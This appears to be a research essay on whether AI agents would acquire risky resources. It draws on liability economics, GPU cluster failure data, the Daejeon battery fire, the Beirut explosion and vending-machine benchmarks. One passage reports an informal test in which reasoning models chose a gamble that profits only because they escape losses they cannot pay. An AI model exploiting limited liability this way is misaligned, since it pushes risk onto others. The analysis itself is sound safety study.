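Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in too much risky activity and, if they have to pay for every accident they cause, take too little care. Those with very few assets take no care at all. Somebody with \$30,000 treats an accident that causes \$100,000 of harm as if it cost \$30,000, because that is all they can pay. An electricity company with assets of \$100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because others would bear most of that damage.

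In the extreme case, all the damage falls on strangers the agent doesn't care about. The holding in the table is then worth 33.6 to the agent and does about 40.3 of damage to the strangers, so everyone together is 6.7 worse off. Apart from the benefits, the agent's assets and goals develop as they would have without the holding, so the imitation argument applies unchanged. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what helps an agent achieve its own goals, so damage to others doesn't weaken it.

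The result depends on what the agent cares about, because damage to anything it values counts as its own loss. If it weights strangers' losses at $w$ times its own, it should give up this holding only if $60w > 50$, which means $w$ is above about 0.83. An agent that cares half as much about strangers as about itself therefore keeps the holding.

Oil companies provide real examples of walking away from a harmful holding. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a company that began operating in New Mexico in 2015, filed for bankruptcy within four years, and left behind 401 wells. Many are idle, and some may already have no owner able to plug them.

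Making companies pay for the damage they cause can change which assets they hold. In 2001, Texas passed a law that, according to the American Economic Association, required drillers to buy insurance against damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms then produced less and did substantially less environmental harm. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. The small firms had kept some wells partly because bankruptcy would protect them if anything went wrong.

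### Isolation, repair and insurance

One could reply that these problems are temporary. A sufficiently capable agent could store its petrol far from its house, replace worn parts before they broke, and insure against the remaining risks. Richard Ngo makes a version of this reply to Neyer, arguing that an advanced AI could probably solve most breakdown problems.

Repair lowers the hazard rate $h$, and isolation lowers the damage $D$. If the agent spends $c$ per period on such measures, the holding is worth having as long as

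$$c + hD < b,$$

with $h$ and $D$ at their new, lower values. In the running example, $hD$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 1, so the agent loses by keeping the holding. Halving either $h$ or $D$ brings expected damage down to 0.6, and the holding is then worth keeping if the improvement costs less than 0.4 per period.

If neither measure uses any resources, halving the damage makes the holding worth 13.4, while halving the hazard rate through repair makes it worth 20.1, because the holding also lasts longer. If $D$ is 200, neither makes the holding worth keeping, and repair is the worse of the two. The holding is then worth about −50 with half the hazard rate and about −34 with half the damage, because a more reliable holding exposes the agent to a bad risk for longer.

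Isolation can also reduce the benefit. Petrol in a depot twenty kilometres away is safer than petrol in the cellar, but much less useful in a power cut. If safe storage reduces the benefit from 1 to 0.5 per period, halving the damage no longer makes this holding worth keeping.

Insurance changes who pays for the damage without reducing it. A fair premium for the holding in the example would be 1.2 per period, which is more than the holding earns, so even with insurance the holding is still worth −6.7. Insurance can help a risk-averse agent keep a holding that is worth having on average, but it cannot make a harmful one worthwhile unless the insurer undercharges or reduces the damage.

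Limited liability also discourages agents from buying insurance. Shavell points out that if the person with \$30,000 buys full cover for a \$100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. This helps explain why the Texas law had to make insurance compulsory. If insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are, those who buy cover may also become less careful.

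Insurers have limits too. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that the most commercial cover any company can assemble is about \$20 billion, and considers existential risks uninsurable. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that cyberattack insurance has to deal with losses that hit many customers at once and a shortage of data on past incidents. An AI more powerful than everyone else combined could not insure its largest losses, because nobody else could pay for them.

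The reply from capability also assumes that the agent wants to prevent the damage. Being better able to contain a danger does little for other people if the agent has no reason to contain it. Suppose an agent's holding does damage of 60, but the agent can lose at most 30. Halving the damage would save other people 0.6 per period on average and save the agent nothing, so a selfish agent would pay nothing for it. It would still pay for repairs, because they make its own loss less likely.

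Greater ability may even make an agent better at exploiting its limited liability. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave several language models a game with a starting budget of one dollar. In each round, the player chose between a silver coin, which always paid one dollar, and a gold coin, which was equally likely to win or lose ten. The game ended if the player ran out of money. With three rounds to play, starting with the gold coin gives the higher expected final budget, about \$6.88 against \$6.50, but only because the player never pays the nine dollars it would owe after losing. Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when encouraged to think for as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. With ten rounds, where staying in the game matters more, they chose silver even with time to think. The researchers did not present this informal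 test, which used a few prompts on models from early 2025, as statistical evidence.

The designer of such an agent cannot close the loophole by increasing the penalty. In the last round of the customer example, changing the value of a very dissatisfied customer from −100 to −1,000 has no effect on an assistant that can lose only 10. Increasing the reward for a satisfied customer doesn't help either, because the extreme answer satisfies customers most often. A bonus of more than 8 for leaving the customer neutral does work, since only the safe action has that outcome. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome in this way if some action shares no possible outcomes with the actions that risk it. Without such an action, they cannot guarantee that any system of rewards will work.

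Finally, the reply assumes that the drawbacks of safety measures become small as intelligence increases. Gallow warns against armchair claims that the drawbacks of acquiring resources shrink with intelligence, and the same warning applies to containing them. A capable agent could probably build a blast wall with less labour and concrete than we could, but if its goal were an unspoiled landscape, the wall itself would still be a drawback.

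Capable agents can also acquire more dangerous things. If an agent cuts its hazard rate to a tenth but replaces its petrol with something that does twenty times as much damage, its expected loss per period doubles. Whether $hD$ rises or falls as agents become more capable depends on what they choose to hold, and the reply contains no reason to expect that they will avoid things more dangerous than petrol.

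## How real holdings fail: computing clusters, batteries and AI-run businesses

Most lists of resources that an AI would want include computing power, and several companies that own a lot of it have published how often it breaks. A failed chip seldom damages other equipment, but it can stop thousands of working chips and wipe out hours of their work. Stored batteries and chemicals can do far worse. (As before, any calculation without a named source is an illustration.)

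### Why one failed chip stops the rest

Companies train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, usually with eight to a server. In synchronous training, all the GPUs work on the same step at the same time and combine their results before any starts the next, so if one GPU stops, the rest have to wait. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the software connecting the GPUs typically needs a fixed list of members when it starts, so the operator can't just drop the broken one. Every GPU has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeat the work done since then.

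This is a spreading loss, because the other GPUs would have kept working if the failed one had never been part of the job. A slow GPU can do similar damage without failing, since all the others have to wait for it at every step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup, cites a study in which slow components affected 59 percent of large jobs and delayed them by about 35 percent on average.

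### How often large jobs fail

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. The job averaged one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on a single GPU would run for almost six years between interruptions.

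Large computing jobs fail often because they have so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a GPU and the network lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would still fail within half an hour. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found in 11 months of data from two Meta clusters that the time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to the number of GPUs in a job.

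The table compares these results with two newer datasets. Lablup's figures come from a cluster that trained a model on 480 GPUs in late 2025. The conversions assume eight GPUs per server.

| Source | GPUs in the job | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, projection | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 29,000 |
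| *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 56.2 hours | 27,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

These sources count interruptions differently, so the table doesn't show whether hardware is getting better or worse. Lablup's figure, for example, includes some runs that operators ended themselves. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 GPUs as on the older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

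An interruption often leaves the GPU intact. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. In such cases the owner loses time on the job but no equipment.

### The checkpoint formula

An operator can limit the damage by saving checkpoints more often, but saving takes time. John Young worked out a formula for the best compromise in 1974, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) describes how John Daly later refined it to include recovery time.

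Suppose saving a checkpoint takes $C$ hours and the operator saves one every $T$ hours. If a single processor runs for $m$ hours between failures on average, a job with $N$ processors runs for $m/N$ hours. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so it destroys $T/2$ hours of work on average. The share of time lost is therefore about

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{m}.$$

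As *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes, the loss is smallest when the two terms are equal. That happens at $T = \sqrt{2Cm/N}$, and the share of time lost is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2CN}{m}}.$$

Let $C$ be 0.1 hours and $m$ be 50,000 hours. A job with 1,000 GPUs should then save a checkpoint about every three hours and will lose 6 percent of its time, while a job with 16,000 GPUs should save one every 47 minutes and will lose 25 percent. The larger job still produces more in total, equivalent to about 12,000 failure-free GPUs compared with about 940 for the smaller job. But each additional GPU contributes less as the job grows, adding 0.91 of a failure-free GPU's output to the smaller job and only 0.62 to the larger one.

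Taken literally, the formula implies that adding GPUs to a job reduces its total output once it has more than about 111,000. A job that size would fail every 27 minutes, and *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that such formulas are valid only if saving and recovery take little time compared with the gap between failures. In an exact calculation that assumes randomly timed failures and instant restarts, output peaks near 400,000 GPUs. By either calculation, a large enough synchronous job would run faster with fewer GPUs, as long as checkpoints took the same time. The spare GPUs still wouldn't harm their owner, who could leave them out of the job.

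Real checkpoints can be much faster than six minutes. Llama 3's training lost less than 10 percent of its time, which by the formula means that each checkpoint took less than a minute. Lablup's checkpoints took 18 to 32 seconds. With failures 56.2 hours apart, Lablup calculated that saving checkpoints and repeating lost work took up between 1.8 and 3.2 percent of training time, depending on how often the operators saved.

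The simple formula leaves out restart time. Loading data took Lablup's cluster 33 minutes on average, which adds about one percentage point to the loss. Reading the checkpoint back may be only a small part of a restart. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took 11.8 percent of the time between a failure and the next completed training step. Restart losses grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the losses in the formula grow only with the square root of that number, so restarts matter most in the biggest jobs.

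The formula also assumes a steady failure rate, but on the larger of Meta's two research clusters, the rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year.

### A hundred thousand GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report that their job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 useful minutes out of every 18, or 44 percent.

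The larger job still produces more, equivalent to about 44,000 perfect GPUs compared with 31,000 for the smaller job. But the owner has added 68,000 GPUs to gain the output of 13,000 perfect ones, so each new GPU contributes about a fifth of what it could do alone.

To isolate failures, the researchers divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that a failure takes only one group offline while the other 11 continue. When they deliberately stopped one group, the whole job stalled for about three minutes in total. From this they calculated that useful time would rise to 80 percent. Like the 44 percent, this is an estimate based on measured recovery times, not an average over a long run. Isolation has a drawback here too, since every group needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Smaller groups would confine failures better but use more memory, and the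 researchers settled on between 10 and 20 groups.

Failures spread much less among GPUs that answer users' requests. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes a cluster of 918 GPUs where each copy of a model typically runs on eight GPUs or fewer, and a failure stalls only that copy. The paper reports 4,443 restarts over 18 weeks of a kind that left the GPUs usable. These wasted 2,375 GPU-hours, or about half a GPU-hour each, while a ten-minute stall of 100,000 GPUs would waste nearly 17,000. How far a failure spreads therefore depends heavily on how the owner connects the chips, so knowing the chip alone isn't enough to determine $D$.

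### Servers worth getting rid of

Some servers do enough damage that a cluster is better off without them. Kokolis and colleagues use the term "lemon nodes" for servers that repeatedly cause jobs to fail but pass the usual health checks. The 24 they found in the larger cluster made up 1.2 percent of its servers but affected 13 percent of its daily jobs. After the operators began isolating and replacing lemon nodes, the failure rate of large jobs fell from 14 to 4 percent.

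Discarding a server took almost no effort, since anyone can switch one off. Knowing which servers to discard was harder, because identifying an unreliable one takes a long record of failures, and the server keeps ruining jobs in the meantime. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

Hardware failures also affected jobs running on working hardware. When a large, important job restarts, the scheduling software may remove less important jobs to make room for it. Kokolis and colleagues estimated that 16 percent of the output lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster came from jobs removed this way. One job with 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times and caused 548 such removals.

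Silent errors, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without stopping, are harder to contain because training spreads them to the other GPUs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from silent errors and other numerical problems to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

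A checkpoint limits the damage only if the operator saved it before the error. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, show that Young's checkpoint interval works when operators detect errors quickly. When detection takes a very long time, the best interval is at least as long as the detection time.

### The Daejeon battery fire

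On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded in the backup power system of a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. ESS News' *South Korea hit by 'digital Pearl Harbor'* reports that the fire started when technicians disconnected a battery module to move it, and that it burned for almost 22 hours.

The fire destroyed all 384 batteries in the backup system (The Asia Business Daily, *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*). It also directly damaged 96 of the centre's 647 government computer systems (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*), and many others went offline. Three days later only 62 of the 647 were working again, and officials expected to need four weeks to set up replacements for the 96 in another city (The Asia Business Daily, *96 Systems Completely Destroyed, Four Weeks Expected for Relocation and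 Setup*). By 23 October the government had restored 450 services out of a revised total of 709 (w.media, 2025, *South Korea DC fire*).

The servers also made the fire harder to fight. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*, firefighters used gas because large amounts of water could have damaged the data.

Better backups would have greatly reduced the harm. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems had a separate server ready to take over, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems did.

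The Daejeon fire is a clear counterexample to confined loss, and it also shows a danger that the earlier bound on slow disposal leaves out. That bound assumed that a holding is no more likely to fail while its owner is getting rid of it, but moving the battery seems to have set off the explosion. A single fire can't show that backup batteries aren't worth having, because it is little evidence of the hazard rate, and a data centre without them would risk losing its servers in every power cut.

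### The Beirut explosion

In 2013 a cargo ship carrying ammonium nitrate became stranded in Beirut after its operator abandoned it, and the cargo later came ashore, according to Interconnected Disaster Risks' *Beirut explosion*. Ammonium nitrate is a useful resource for making fertilizer and mining explosives. Reuters quoted Lebanon's president as saying that 2,750 tonnes of it had sat at the port for six years without safety measures.

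The explosion in Beirut on 4 August 2020 killed more than 200 people, wounded more than 6,000 and displaced around 300,000, according to the World Bank's *Beirut Rapid Damage and Needs Assessment*, produced with the United Nations and the European Union. The blast destroyed most of Lebanon's grain reserves and nearly all of its largest port, and severely damaged buildings up to five kilometres away.

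The World Bank estimated the physical damage at \$3.8 billion to \$4.6 billion, of which \$350 million was at the port, according to The National. More than 90 percent of the damage was therefore outside the port, where the chemical was stored. Middle East Insurance Review reports a further \$2.9 billion to \$3.5 billion in lost economic activity.

These figures give a rough idea of how safe such a holding would have to be. The damage was \$6.7 billion by the lower estimates, leaving out the deaths and injuries. Even if the chance of an explosion had been only one in a thousand per year, the expected damage would have been \$6.7 million a year, with no benefit to offset it because nobody was using the cargo.

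The ship's operator had walked away, as the oil companies did from their unplugged wells. Whoever ends up with an abandoned holding may not have chosen to acquire it, and an argument about which resources an agent would seek doesn't cover that case. An agent that cared only about its own wealth would not have counted most of the damage as a loss. But the explosion also destroyed the port where the chemical was stored, so even a selfish owner of the port would have been better off without the chemical.

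### AI agents that manage stock

These disasters involved people and institutions, so they don't show how an AI would manage a risky holding. Some recent tests put language models in charge of simulated businesses whose stock can lose value. An early test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had an agent run a vending machine, and the agent's performance often got worse over long periods.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the costs of holding stock an explicit part of such a test. An agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, buying from a catalogue of 1,372 products. Its goal is to maximize the total of its final cash and unexpired stock, with the stock valued at cost. The warehouse charges 0.03 yuan per unit per day, and goods expire 30 or 90 days after they arrive. Selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. The agent can throw away stock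 in the warehouse, but taking anything out of a machine requires a visit that costs 35 yuan.

The stock therefore has none of the protections that make a resource harmless. It costs money to keep, it decays, and a forgotten snack can cost the agent hundreds of times its price. An agent that discards a product also loses what it paid for it, though that is a cost of buying the product rather than of discarding it.

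Shi and colleagues ran each of five models three times and compared them with a simple program that uses the newsvendor rule from inventory theory. The rule weighs the profit from selling one more unit against the loss if nobody buys it. If a sale earns 3 yuan and an unsold unit loses 1 yuan, a shop should stock enough to meet demand 75 percent of the time. If spoilage raises the loss to 3 yuan, the target falls to 50 percent. Higher holding costs make the shop buy less, but they don't make the first few units harmful.

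| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. Some models held too much stock and others too little. In one run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, including some that had not sold in over a month. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse, costing about 65 yuan a day in rent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock of any manager, but its machines were completely empty about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its gross profit as the test went on,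 but higher warehouse and visit costs used up most of the gain.

These results show that capable models can misjudge how much to hold, but not whether holding costs were the reason. Kimi K3 might have overlooked the rent or overestimated demand, and the test has no version that changes only the holding costs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same models with rent, expiry and fines switched off and checking whether they buy more.
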